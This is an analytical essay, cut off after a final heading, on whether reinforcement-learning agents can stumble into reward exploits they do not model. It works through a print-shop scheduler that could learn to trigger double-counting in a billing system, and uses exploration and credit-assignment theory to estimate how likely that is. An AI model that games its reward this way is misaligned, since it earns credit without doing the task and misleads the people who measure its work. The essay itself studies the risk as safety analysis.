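# Exploration and Credit Assignment as Limits on Learning Exploits an Agent Does Not Model

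## The argument and the terms it uses

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns from a numerical score, called the reward, rather than from being shown the right answers. The program acts, its surroundings respond, and a training procedure uses the resulting reward to make higher-scoring behaviour more likely. In *The Challenge of Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton (1992) traced the name to Marvin Minsky's work of 1961 and distinguished the field by its trial-and-error search and by rewards that may arrive long after the actions that earned them.

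An exploit is behaviour that raises the measured reward without doing the intended task. Some exploits are inside the task, as when a program that should write working code writes the expected test outputs instead. An outside exploit works through some part of the world beyond the assigned task, such as an accounting system or a log that another program reads. A common argument for worrying less about outside exploits is that a learner that does not plan cannot aim at an effect it does not model. It can learn such an exploit only if it stumbles on it during training and the resulting reward strengthens the actions that caused it. The core of this argument is sound, but how much protection these two conditions give depends on a few quantities, which a small example can show.

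### The print shop

A program schedules jobs in a print shop. At each step it sees the queue and sends a job to a press, holds it, or resubmits it. It earns one unit of reward for every job that the billing system counts as done. The program never observes the billing system, which has a fault that makes it count jobs twice after one particular sequence of resubmissions. The extra reward arrives some time later, mixed in with the ordinary variation in reward.

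| Symbol | Meaning in the print shop | The exploit is harder to learn when it is |
|---|---|---|
| k | number of resubmissions in the sequence | large |
| q | probability that the program takes each step of the sequence | small |
| Δ | extra reward from the double count | small |
| d | steps between the sequence and the extra reward | large |
| σ | typical size of the other variation in reward | large |

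The link from resubmissions to reward is an unmodelled dependency, meaning a causal connection between actions and reward that the agent does not represent and cannot reason about.

The program's policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each situation. An attempt, also called an episode or a rollout, is one run of the policy from the opening of the shop to the final reward. The training procedure runs the policy for one or more attempts, records the situations, actions and rewards, and uses this record to change the policy. It then repeats these steps with the changed policy.

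### What one update does

The simplest rule for changing a policy is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. After one attempt it makes this change:

θ ← θ + α · Σₜ (Gₜ − b) · ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

Here θ stands for the adjustable numbers in the network and α for the size of the step. At time t the program was in situation sₜ and took action aₜ, and π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the policy π gave that action. The gradient ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the direction in which to nudge θ to make the action more probable in that situation. Gₜ is the reward that the program collected from time t onwards, and b is the baseline, an estimate of what it would have collected anyway. The update makes the action more probable if Gₜ is above b and less probable if it is below. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the rule as supervised learning in which the labels are the actions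 the program took, weighted by how well they turned out. Nothing in the formula describes how the shop or the billing system works, and applying it requires only running the policy and reading off the reward.

A baseline that does not depend on the action makes the update less noisy without changing its average direction. In practice, it can determine whether training works at all. With rewards of 0 and 1 and no baseline, a failed attempt contributes nothing to the update. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) compared training with and without a baseline on a language model learning to use tools on mathematics tests. After 700 training steps, the version that subtracted the average reward reached a mean accuracy of 36.2 per cent, with 3.3 tool calls per attempt. The version without a baseline, which learned only from successes, reached 9.8 per cent and made no tool calls.

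The sum in the formula runs over the actions that the program took, so an action it did not take has no term. Suppose that at one decision the policy gives probability 0.6 to running the shortest job, 0.399 to running the oldest, and 0.001 to resubmitting. The policy stores a separate score for each action and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides by the total. The program runs the shortest job, collects 12 against a baseline of 10, and updates with a step size of 0.1. The probability of the shortest job rises to about 0.638, and the probability of resubmitting falls from 0.00100 to 0.00098. If the program had collected 8 instead, the probability of resubmitting would have risen to 0.00101. The probability of resubmitting changes only because the probabilities must add up to one, so both figures would be the same however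 large the payoff of resubmitting was.

The update averaged over infinitely many attempts does contain a term for the double-counting sequence, weighted by the probability that the sequence occurs. But real training uses a finite batch, so the update contains this term only if some attempt in the batch included the sequence.

It does not even help much if another learner finds the exploit, so long as only its scores come across. *Experience Sharing in Mutual Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Language Models* (2026) examines language models that train side by side, and includes a scheme in which each model judges its own attempts against its peers' rewards as well. The paper proves that when a peer succeeds with a response that the learner never sampled, the learner's update has no direct term for that response. The peer's reward only changes how heavily the learner weighs its own failures.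 (Copying the peer's actual response into the learner's training data would be another matter.)

### Value estimates and group comparison

Not every learner adjusts its policy directly. Q-learning, the standard example of value learning, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward that follows action a in situation s. When the program takes the action, receives reward r and lands in situation s′, the estimate moves towards what just happened:

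Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η · [r + γ · maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The step size is η, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later reward count for less. The program then mostly takes the action with the highest estimate. If the estimates are stored in a table, the entry for an untried action never changes, so practitioners have the program take a random action a small fraction of the time. This is undirected exploration, which tries actions by chance without seeking out what is new or uncertain.

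Much current training of language models uses group comparison. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model makes several attempts at the same problem, and the training procedure subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the spread. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) explain in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* that the group average replaces a critic, a second network that learns what reward to expect and takes a lot of compute to train and memory to store. They prove that in the limit GRPO does as well as an algorithm with access to the true expected reward. But knowing the true expected reward only changes how the attempts in a group are weighted. It doesn't add attempts, so a group in which no attempt resubmits in the right order carries no information about the billing fault.

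### Sampling and credit

The argument now comes down to two conditions.

The sampling condition is that at least one attempt during training contains the complete exploit. The hit rate, p, is the probability that a single attempt contains it. If the exploit has k steps, and the print-shop program gets one chance at the sequence per attempt and takes each step with probability q regardless of what came before, then p = qᵏ.

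The credit condition is that the reward strengthens, on balance, the actions that caused it. Credit assignment means deciding which earlier actions a reward should strengthen or weaken, and the rules above do it crudely. When Δ arrives, REINFORCE credits all the actions before it, both the k resubmissions and the d ordinary steps in between. An unrelated rise in reward, of size σ, strengthens the same actions in the same way. Language-model training is often cruder still. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) analyses a set-up in which every token (word or fragment of a word) in a response receives the same reward. If the attempt ends before the double count reaches the books, no action's total reward includes Δ.

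Both conditions are matters of degree. A hit rate of one in a million rules out very little for a learner that makes a billion attempts, and unrelated variation in reward tends to average out over enough successes. Anyone who cites "the agent could only find it by accident" as a reason for confidence should therefore give at least a rough value for p and for the number of attempts.

### How the probability of an untried action can still change

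A policy can become more likely to do something it has never tried, so a version of the argument that rules this out is too strong. In the worked example, resubmitting became slightly more likely when the shortest job went badly. Zhu and colleagues studied this effect in language models by training only on failures. Penalising a wrong answer takes probability away from its tokens and redistributes it among the alternatives according to the probability each already has. On mathematics problems, this training improved on the starting model at every number of tries per problem, from one to 256. Their explanation is that the method refines what the model already knows rather than introducing entirely new behaviour. An exploit that starts with a probability of one in a billion gains almost nothing from this redistribution.

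Shared parameters have a larger effect. A neural network uses the same numbers θ in every situation, so a change that suits one situation leaks into others. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) gives the size of the leak. If the program updates on response y to problem x, the log-probability of some other response y′ to problem x′ changes, to a first approximation, by

Δ log π(y′ | x′) ≈ η · K · A

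where A is the reward minus the baseline for the response it did sample, and K measures how far the two responses' gradients point the same way. (The Δ in this formula means "change in", and has nothing to do with the print shop's extra reward.) If K is positive, rewarding y also raises y′, sampled or not. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) carries the same calculation through token by token: the change at one prompt adds up contributions from all the prompts in training.

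Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, measured something close to the size of this leak in value learners playing Atari games. After a single update, on a batch of as few as 32 recorded steps, the preferred action changed in roughly 10 per cent of all situations. The researchers had asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates such a change would take, and the median guess was 1,000. The churn also provided some exploration. In many games the learner did well with its random actions switched off, and performance often collapsed only when the researchers removed most of the churn too. Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, found that unintended changes in the value estimates and in the policy each cause more of the other.

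The 10 per cent figure does not carry over directly to the print shop. The agents it was measured on always take the action with the highest estimate, so a tiny change can switch their choice when two estimates are close. Schaul and colleagues found less churn where the gaps between estimates were wider, and they expect agents to switch mostly to actions already rated nearly as high as the best one. Resubmitting a finished job is not rated that high, and the exploit requires k such steps in a row.

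An exploit's payoff cannot influence the policy until some attempt contains the exploit. Before then, the exploit can still become more likely because of other actions and their rewards. If it resembles something that training rewards, K is positive and its probability can rise steadily. Generalisation from easier or partly rewarded behaviour is therefore the main way round the sampling condition.

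### Three meanings of "without a model"

People who make the argument often say that the agent has no model, which can mean three separate claims. The argument depends on only one of them.

"Model-free" can describe the training algorithm. REINFORCE, Q-learning and GRPO are all model-free in this sense because they adjust a policy or a value estimate from sampled rewards, without predicting what untried actions would cause. A model-based learner makes such predictions and uses them to choose or evaluate actions. Anyone can check which kind an algorithm is by reading the training code.

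"Model-free" can also mean that the trained policy has no knowledge of the world. That was a fair assumption about a network that started from random numbers and played Atari, but it is a poor one about a language model that has read a great deal about invoices, retries and duplicate charges before it first tries to run a print shop. GRPO is just as model-free when it trains such a policy, but the policy may give the right sequence a fairly high probability from the start. Coverage is the usual word for how much probability the starting policy already gives to the behaviour that training would have to find. One of Zhu and colleagues' experiments shows how much unused ability a starting policy can have. They took a model that has a separate "thinking" mode, switched that mode off, and trained it with GRPO. Its accuracy on a mathematics test reached 93.9 per cent, against 94.5 per cent for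 the original model with thinking switched on. A model-free algorithm can even train a policy that plans internally.

The argument requires only that the agent does not represent the particular dependency behind the exploit. A planner with a detailed simulator of presses, paper and deadlines, but no billing system, calculates that resubmitting finished jobs gains nothing. It can no more predict that those jobs will be counted twice than REINFORCE can, which learns without a model. Learning the simulator from experience does not by itself solve this problem. Murphy (2024), in the survey *Reinforcement Learning*, points out that model-based and model-free learners both have to explore to gather the data they learn from. A model fitted to attempts without a double count is unlikely to predict one.

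Training an agent with a model-free algorithm therefore does not establish that it has no model of the billing system. That inference was reasonable for small networks trained from scratch, but it fails for any policy that starts training with prior knowledge.

### Turner's essay

Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), an essay on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI alignment research, is a well-known statement of the outlook behind the argument. Turner suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater", because reward changes the network during training. He argues against picturing a trained agent as something that wants reward. Suppose a person presses a button whenever a robot puts trash in the can. Each press strengthens whatever computation led the robot to do so. The robot may later work out that the button is what changes it, but no past update has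 strengthened reaching for the button, so Turner sees no reason why the robot should start reaching for it.

Turner argues that reinforcement learning's convergence proofs do not show that a real agent would learn to seize the button. The proofs establish convergence to the best possible policy, which for collecting reward would include seizing the button, but they rest on conditions that real agents do not meet. No practical agent meets the sampling condition, because an agent that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself. The credit condition applies to his example of a robot that hits the button by chance early in training. He does not dispute that credit assignment would make the robot more likely to hit it again, and he advises keeping the button out of reach until the robot can understand what pressing it would do. This is workable for a button, but the print shop's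 owners cannot take the same precaution with the billing fault because they do not know it exists.

Turner has since narrowed the essay's claims. In November 2022 he withdrew the statement that reward reinforces the computations that came before it, saying this was not true in general. In September 2023 he added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, such as REINFORCE and its widely used descendant PPO. He had already acknowledged in the original text that starting from a pretrained language model changes things in a way he had not analysed. Critics have raised related objections, chiefly that systems which plan do optimise reward and that training can produce such systems.

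Turner's thesis is also about what a trained agent will value, whereas the argument about exploits is about which behaviours training can install. A program in the print shop could resubmit jobs in the profitable order all day without representing reward. Exploration matters to both questions, and commenters on the essay disagreed about its role. Steve Byrnes, an alignment researcher, thought incomplete exploration very important. He argued that if reward and task completion go together in everything the agent has experienced, it may come to want to complete the task, and later avoid experiences that would change what it wants. Paul Christiano, who helped to develop training from human feedback, replied that this works only if reward and task completion agree perfectly in practice, which he called an extremely strong condition. Lukas Finnveden added that small gaps between the two may be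 present almost all the time.

For the print shop, Byrnes and Christiano can both be right. If k is large and q is small, the double count may never occur in training, in which case the policy will develop as if the billing system counted correctly. But suppose the shop also counts a large order as two jobs whenever the program splits it in half. Splitting an order takes one action, is rewarded immediately, and is possible every day. This exploit easily meets the sampling and credit conditions, so the argument gives no reason to expect that the program won't learn it.

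## How often random exploration reaches an exploit

Whether training meets the sampling condition depends on the hit rate p and the number of attempts, n. If the attempts are independent, one attempt misses with probability 1 − p and all n miss with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one hit is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has probability p of reaching the exploit, the expected number of attempts up to and including the first hit is w = 1/p. This follows because the program makes one attempt and, with probability 1 − p, misses and is back where it started, so w = 1 + (1 − p)w.

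The actual wait can be far from this average. For small p, the chance that n attempts all miss is close to e^(−np), so the program has a 63 per cent chance of at least one hit in 1/p attempts and a 95 per cent chance in about 3/p. Only the total number of attempts matters, so a hundred copies running in parallel reach the first hit in about a hundredth of the time.

### Waiting times in the print shop

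Since p = qᵏ for an exploit of k steps, the expected wait is 1/qᵏ attempts. If the program picks uniformly among A actions at every step, then q = 1/A and the expected wait is Aᵏ attempts. The second column below uses A = 3 because the print-shop program has three actions. The last column is for a policy that resubmits once in a thousand decisions.

| Steps (k) | Expected attempts, q = 1/3 | Expected attempts, q = 0.1 | Expected attempts, q = 0.001 |
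|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 9 | 100 | 1 million |
| 4 | 81 | 10,000 | 1 trillion |
| 8 | 6,561 | 100 million | 10²⁴ |

The chance of reaching an exploit at random depends on both its length and q. A program is more likely to complete eight steps at q = 1/3 than two steps at q = 0.001. In a million attempts, it will almost certainly hit the four-step sequence if q is 0.1, but has a one-in-a-million chance if q is 0.001.

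Real exploits can also be much easier to hit than the table suggests. The table allows one chance at the sequence per attempt. If the program makes a thousand decisions a day and the sequence can start at any of them, the hit rate can be up to a thousand times higher, which turns one in 10,000 into nearly one in ten. The table also treats the steps as independent, but taking an action once can make a policy more likely to take it again. Suppose a policy resubmits a job with probability q = 0.001 but, after each resubmission, resubmits again half the time. It completes four resubmissions in a row with probability 0.001 × 0.5³, or one in 8,000, while the independent calculation gives one in a trillion. Anyone estimating p by multiplying average action frequencies should check whether the steps are dependent.

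### Deep Sea

*Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) describes Deep Sea, a task that is hard almost entirely because of the waiting time before the agent first reaches the reward. A boat starts each attempt in the top left corner of an N-by-N grid. At each of N steps, it drops one row and moves either left or right. A chest lies in the bottom right corner, and a single left move puts it out of reach. Each right move carries a penalty of 0.01/N. In the original task, the chest may hold treasure or a bomb. *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Doron and colleagues, 2019) includes a version as a standard test. In that version, the chest gives a reward of 1, so a perfect attempt scores 0.99. The two actions have arbitrary labels, and the label that means "right" is chosen at random for each cell and stays fixed throughout training.

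An agent that picks actions at random moves right all N times with probability 2⁻ᴺ. The expected wait is about a thousand attempts for N = 10, a million for N = 20, and 10¹⁵ for N = 50. The small penalty for moving right makes the problem worse, because until the agent has found the treasure, all its experience teaches it not to move right.

*Space-sampled Value Decay* (2026) explains that the scrambled labels rule out shortcuts such as always choosing the same action. That shortcut can work in the print shop, where the exploit is one action repeated k times. If the network becomes slightly more likely to resubmit, it does so at all k steps at once, so doubling q multiplies the hit rate by 2ᵏ. A four-step run of resubmissions then becomes 16 times as likely.

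A recent experiment lets us check the waiting-time formula. Luo (2026), in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, ran a purely random policy on Deep Sea at three depths, with 100 campaigns of 12,000 attempts at each depth. The policy found the goal in 100 campaigns at depth 12, 75 at depth 14 and 32 at depth 16. Reaching the goal in the corner cell at depth N takes N − 1 moves to the right, so p = 2⁻⁽ᴺ⁻¹⁾, and the formula predicts 99.7, 77 and 31.

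Luo also ran learning agents with the same number of attempts, and some did worse than random play. At depth 14, DQN (Q-learning with a neural network in place of the table) found the goal in 5 of 15 runs, and Disco103, an update rule discovered by machine search, found it in 6. A2C, a policy-gradient method with a critic, found it in 12, about as often as random play, though its success rate at the end of training was zero. The penalty for moving right is a likely reason for the poor results, since a learner that responds to it explores the right-hand side less and less. Ordinary learning can therefore lower the hit rate p during training.

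### Directed exploration without a model

Deep Sea is easy for an agent that explores deliberately. Suppose the agent moves right wherever it knows which label means "right", and guesses elsewhere. A wrong guess makes the reward unreachable on that attempt but reveals the labels in that cell, so each attempt gets at least one cell further along the diagonal. Osband and colleagues show that this strategy reaches the reward in at most N attempts, and in (N + 1)/2 on average. For N = 50, that is about 25 attempts, compared with about 10¹⁵ for random exploration.

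That rule works only for Deep Sea, but more general strategies achieve something similar. An optimistic agent acts as if the chest held treasure until experience rules it out, and also needs at most N attempts. Before each attempt, a randomised agent draws one value function from those that fit its experience so far, and follows it to the end. About half the draws favour the chest, so it needs about 2N attempts. These strategies use deep exploration, which means choosing an action partly for what it will allow the agent to learn several steps later. An agent that considers only what the next step will teach it never reaches the chest, because once it knows the labels in the first cell, moving right there reduces its reward and teaches it nothing immediately.

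*Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (Osband, Blundell and colleagues, 2016) applied the randomised strategy to neural networks. Bootstrapped DQN keeps several value estimates, trains each on a different random resampling of the same experience, and picks one to follow for a whole attempt. If that estimate happens to rate the far right highly, the agent keeps moving right, whereas with ordinary random exploration an unusual action at one step is usually followed by a normal one at the next.

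Later work improved the scaling considerably:

- *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) added a fixed random network to each of 20 value estimates, so that they go on disagreeing about places the agent has never visited. Learning time then grew roughly as N³ for sizes up to 60. Without the addition, the method did not scale.
- *Efficient Exploration via Epistemic-Risk-Seeking Policy Optimization* (2023) found that a plain actor-critic method got no further than a depth of around 14 in 100,000 attempts, and that Bootstrapped DQN with ten estimates suddenly failed beyond a size of about 50. The new method in the paper reached the goal at depth 250 in 99 of 100 runs of a million attempts.
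- Vashishtha (2026), in *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution*, got by with a single network. Learning time grew as about N^1.45, and the method solved N = 50 in about 1,925 attempts. At N = 20, plain DQN failed in all ten runs.

None of these methods uses a model of the environment. The exponential wait therefore comes from undirected exploration, and being model-free is not a good reason to think an agent won't find a long exploit. *Provably Efficient and Agile Randomized Q-Learning* (2025) adds theoretical support with a form of Q-learning that explores through random sampling, though it warns that an earlier way of randomising the learning rate could bring back an exponential dependence on the length of an attempt.

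Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) write in *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* that practical deep reinforcement learning still explores largely through local random changes to actions. This may change, because their model-free method, DEVOTE, reached new situations more effectively and earned more reward than strong competing methods, including model-based ones.

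Directed exploration needs a signal to guide it. Vashishtha's method mixes real experience with invented transitions that carry random positive rewards, which makes unvisited places look promising. Without the invented transitions, it failed in all ten runs at N = 20. A Deep Sea agent can also see where it is, which helps a great deal because the grid has only N² cells and each move right takes the agent somewhere visibly new.

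An outside exploit may offer no such trail. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025), a survey of learning guarantees, gives the best general rate as about S·A·T³/ε² attempts to come within ε of the best policy, where S is the number of distinct situations, A the number of actions and T the number of steps in an attempt. This is polynomial in T but proportional to S. The print-shop program sees the queue but not the billing system, so its screen may look the same after three correct resubmissions as after none. To track its progress, the program would have to treat every recent history of actions as a separate situation. There are Aᵏ histories of length k, so S, and therefore the number of attempts, again grows exponentially with k.

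No learning algorithm avoids this on every task. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, prove that for any learning algorithm, and any A and T, some deterministic task requires at least T(⌈Aᵀ/2⌉ − 1) steps of experience for an even chance of finding the best policy. The task is like a combination lock, in that only one sequence of actions is rewarded, and trying any other rules out only that sequence.

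But if the screen shows how many times the program has resubmitted each job, a novelty-seeking learner will run the counter up because high values are new, and may reach the double count in a few attempts. The length of an exploit can therefore matter less than whether the agent can see its progress towards it.

### Why random exploration often works

PPO and DQN both explore randomly, yet they learn many games with long attempts. They would learn few of these games if undirected exploration always took exponential time. To explain their success, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan built tables of every situation and transition in 155 deterministic tasks: 67 based on Atari games, 55 on levels of the Procgen games and 33 on small grid worlds.

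They then calculated the value of each action to an agent that takes it and acts randomly afterwards. In about two-thirds of the tasks, always picking the action with the highest such value is optimal. PPO found the best policy within five million steps in 80 of the 104 tasks with this property, but in only 15 of the 51 without it. In many games, a good first move seems to be good even if the player acts randomly afterwards, so random attempts can reveal it even if none of them is a perfect game.

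The effective horizon turns this into a measure of difficulty. It comes from a simple algorithm, Greedy Over Random Policy (GORP). To choose the first action, GORP tries every sequence of L actions, follows each with random play to the end, repeats this m times per sequence, and averages the rewards. It fixes the first action of the best sequence, then does the same for the second action, and so on. That makes T decisions, Aᴸ sequences for each, m repetitions and up to T steps per repetition:

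T² · Aᴸ · m = T² · Aᴴ, where H = L + log_A m

The effective horizon H is the lowest value of L + log_A m over all L, where m is, for each L, the smallest number that gives GORP at least an even chance of finding the best policy. H replaces the full length T in the exponent.

If only one sequence of actions is rewarded, H is about T, as in the combination lock. If every correct action earns a reward of 1, H is close to 1 and grows only with the logarithm of T. This holds even if all the rewards arrive at the end, because random play to the end still collects them, although the delay makes credit assignment harder. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, H is at most 10.2. The worst-case formula gives about 10²⁵ steps of experience, but PPO and DQN each needed fewer than 1.5 million.

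The measure fits PPO's results well. Across the tasks that PPO solved, the rank correlation between T²Aᴴ and the experience PPO needed was 0.81, compared with 0.24 for the worst-case formula. Half of the estimates were within a factor of 31. For 86 per cent of tasks, the bound with the best threshold correctly predicted whether PPO would succeed. DQN's results predicted PPO's difficulties about as well as the measure did, with a correlation of 0.77.

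The original study covered only deterministic tasks. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) extended it by adding a 25 per cent chance at each step that the previous action repeats. The paper's new algorithm, SQIRL, explores purely at random and looks only a few steps ahead. SQIRL solved 85 per cent of the tasks that both PPO and DQN solved, and none of the tasks that both failed.

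The stochastic version of the measure is the easier one to apply to an exploit:

H = L + log_A(1/g²)

Here g is the smallest difference in estimated value between the best action and the next best, with total reward scaled to be at most 1. Suppose the four-resubmission exploit adds 1 per cent of the maximum reward. After the first resubmission, random play completes the sequence one time in 27, so that first step gains on average 1/27 of the added reward, and it uses up a step that could have gone to a real job. An agent looking one step ahead will probably judge resubmitting a waste. With L = 4 and g = 0.01, the factor Aᴴ is 3⁴ × 10,000, or 810,000. Splitting a large order, the one-step exploit, has a factor of 3 × 10,000, or 30,000, for the same added reward. Each extra step multiplies the factor by three, but cutting the added reward to a tenth multiplies it by a hundred, so a short exploit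 with a small reward can be harder to learn than a longer one with a larger reward.

These are rough figures, and they assume that the rest of the shop's work is no harder than the exploit. The effective horizon also leaves out generalisation between situations, as its developers acknowledge. Nor can anyone calculate it without a full table of the task. For an outside exploit, that table would have to include the billing system with its fault. The measure is still useful for reasoning about kinds of exploit. If an agent can take the first step, carry on more or less at random, and still have a fair chance of the payoff, then random exploration offers little protection. (The definition also allows a pretrained policy to take the place of random play, which can shorten the horizon a great deal.)

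### The myopic exploration gap

The effective horizon describes a task, whereas *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Dann, Mansour and colleagues, 2022) measures how easily a learner can escape its current policy. The paper studies myopic exploration, which adds random variation to the current best policy. The standard version is ε-greedy, familiar from Q-learning, in which the learner chooses an action uniformly at random with probability ε.

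Suppose the learner's current value estimates, f, lead to the policy π_f. For tasks small enough to list in a table, the myopic exploration gap is

α(f) = max over π′ and c ≥ 1 of [V(π′) − V(π_f)] / √c

where V is the expected total reward, between 0 and 1, and π′ is any alternative policy. The number c has to be large enough that the exploring agent takes every action in every situation at least 1/c times as often as π′ does, and at least 1/c times as often as π_f does. So α is large if some better policy lies close enough for random variation to sample it often. It need not be the best policy, only an improvement. (This α has nothing to do with the step size in REINFORCE.)

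Dann and colleagues prove that the learner abandons estimates with a gap of at least α after a number of attempts proportional to T²/α² times a measure of how complex its value functions can be. They also construct tasks in which ε-greedy exploration needs on the order of S/α² attempts, so the dependence on 1/α² is unavoidable in general.

For the print shop, let π_f be a competent policy that never resubmits, and let π′ be the same policy plus the exploit. The exploring agent takes each required step with probability of about ε/A, so c is about (A/ε)ᵏ and

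1/α² ≈ (A/ε)ᵏ / (payoff)²

The numerator is the waiting time again, with q = ε/A. Dividing by the squared payoff accounts for the extra attempts needed to tell a small improvement from chance. With ε = 0.3, A = 3, k = 4 and a payoff of 0.01, the first hit takes about 10,000 attempts, and dividing by the squared payoff raises the total to 100 million. For splitting orders, with k = 1, the total is 100,000.

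I would not put much weight on the absolute numbers, and Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan call these bounds impractical and often vacuous. An agent can learn a large, easily distinguished payoff from far fewer successes than 1/α² suggests. The formula is more useful for comparing exploits than for setting a training budget.

Their grid-world example also shows how ordinary rewards can keep an agent from finding an exploit. The agent has 13 steps to reach a goal. If only the goal gives a reward, α shrinks exponentially with the length of the route. Small rewards along the route can prevent this. But if the small rewards lead into the wrong corner, an ε-greedy agent learns to collect them and gets stuck there, and α is then as small as it would be without them.

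In the print shop, ordinary jobs are this kind of distracting reward. At the start of training, a program that chooses uniformly among three actions completes four resubmissions once in 81 attempts. After it has learned to run jobs, ε-greedy exploration with ε = 0.3 reduces that rate to once in 10,000 attempts. The rate stays there because ε-greedy keeps the probability of every action at or above ε/A.

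A softmax policy trained with REINFORCE has no such floor. Suppose the exploit takes eight steps, so that p starts at 1/6,561, and that p halves every 1,000 attempts as the program gets better at its job. The expected number of hits over unlimited training is then only about 0.22, and the chance of ever seeing the double count is about 20 per cent. Nearly all of that chance falls within the first few thousand attempts, so training for ten times as long would add almost nothing.

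## From the first success to a learned habit

If the print-shop program stumbles on the double count, the update makes that sequence slightly more likely, so the next double count should come slightly sooner. We can see how long this takes to become a habit by reducing the program to two actions. It either works normally and earns r, or carries out the whole exploit and earns r + Δ. It chooses the exploit with probability p = sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z is the only number that training can change.

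REINFORCE's average update to z has two parts:

- With probability p the program takes the exploit. The gradient of the log-probability is 1 − p, so this part is p(1 − p)(r + Δ − b).
- With probability 1 − p it works normally. The gradient is now −p, so this part is −p(1 − p)(r − b).

The ordinary reward r and the baseline b cancel in the sum, leaving p(1 − p)Δ. With a learning rate of η and one update per attempt, z rises at the rate ηΔp(1 − p). A small change in z changes p by p(1 − p) times as much, so

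dp/dt = ηΔp²(1 − p)²

where t counts attempts. The p is squared because the program rarely samples a rare exploit, and because a given change in z barely moves a small probability. Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Ray Interference*, found the same squared term and traced one of the two factors to the agent producing its own training data. In supervised learning, where a teacher supplies the right action every time, that factor disappears, and so do the long plateaus in the learning curve.

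While p is small, the solution is close to p(t) = p₀/(1 − ηΔp₀t), where p₀ is the starting probability. The curve stays nearly flat for a long time, then rises steeply as t approaches 1/(ηΔp₀).

If p₀ = 0.001 and ηΔ = 0.1, the first success comes after 1,000 attempts on average and raises p only to about 0.0011. Reaching p = 0.5 takes about 10,100 attempts. Half of them are needed to raise p from 0.001 to 0.002, and only the last 1,100 or so to raise it from 0.01 to 0.5. The program collects about 80 successes in total, most of them near the end. If p₀ were ten times lower, it would need only about 23 more successes but ten times as many attempts, because the early successes are so far apart.

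### Groups that carry no signal

In GRPO, a group provides no learning signal when all its attempts get the same reward, because every reward minus the average is zero. If rewards are 0 or 1 and each of a group's G attempts succeeds with probability p, the fraction of groups without a signal is pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ (*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, 2026). At p = 0.001 and G = 16, that is 98.4 per cent. More than half the groups have no signal whenever p is below 1 − 2^(−1/G), which is 4.2 per cent for groups of 16. This can also happen on ordinary tasks. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) reports that 85 per cent of groups carried no gradient at the worst point of training.

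When a group does contain a success, GRPO reinforces it strongly. The strength of the push is √(m(G − m))/G for m successes in a group of G attempts, so one success in 16 gives 0.24, nearly half the maximum of 0.5. Because GRPO divides by the spread of rewards in the group, it can also strongly reinforce exploits with small payoffs. If fifteen attempts earn r and one earns r + Δ, that one gets an adjusted reward of √15, or about 3.9, however small Δ is. In the print shop, ordinary reward varies as well, so the payoff counts roughly as Δ/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of ordinary reward. This variation also means that a group without a double count usually still trains the program on ordinary work.

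Dividing by the spread shortens the climb by an amount that depends on the group size. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive the growth equation for GRPO with rewards of 0 and 1. The spread is then √(p(1 − p)), and dividing by it lowers the exponent of p from 2 to 3/2, so the climb takes time proportional to 1/√p₀ instead of 1/p₀. This derivation uses the exact average reward and spread, which GRPO can estimate well only if its groups are large enough to contain successes reliably. Phan, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization*, prove that with a fixed group size G, the average signal shrinks in proportion to p as p approaches zero. The growth equation then contains p² again, multiplied by roughly √G.

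*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) goes further and divides by the success rate itself. With exact success rates, p would grow exponentially from the start, and the climb would take time proportional to log(1/p₀). With G attempts per problem, the extra weight on a rare success can't exceed about G. The method still did much better than REINFORCE on an image-recognition task that started from low success rates. REINFORCE made no real progress even with very many attempts per image, while the new method, learning from equally sparse successes, came close to ordinary supervised training when it had enough attempts.

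Phan and colleagues also analyse how long learning takes in a theoretical model with one right and one wrong response. Plain GRPO learns nothing until a group contains both, so it needs at least 1/(Gp₀) visits to the problem on average. They compare this with a method that shows the model part of a reference solution when it fails, keeps a hinted response only if it beats all the unhinted ones, and then trains on that response without the hint. That method's learning time grows only as log(1/p₀). This agrees with the growth equation, in which the number of successes needed is also logarithmic, because hints remove the wait between successes.

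In their simulation, each hard problem included four decisions with 16 options each, only one of them right, so guessing all four correctly succeeds once in 65,536 attempts on average. Training included about 1,500 attempts at hard problems without hints. Plain GRPO ended at 99.1 per cent on new easy problems and 0.0 per cent on hard ones, whereas the method with hints reached 99.5 per cent on the hard ones. Nobody supplies hints for an outside exploit, but partial rewards and easier tasks can serve a similar purpose.

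### The key and the hammer

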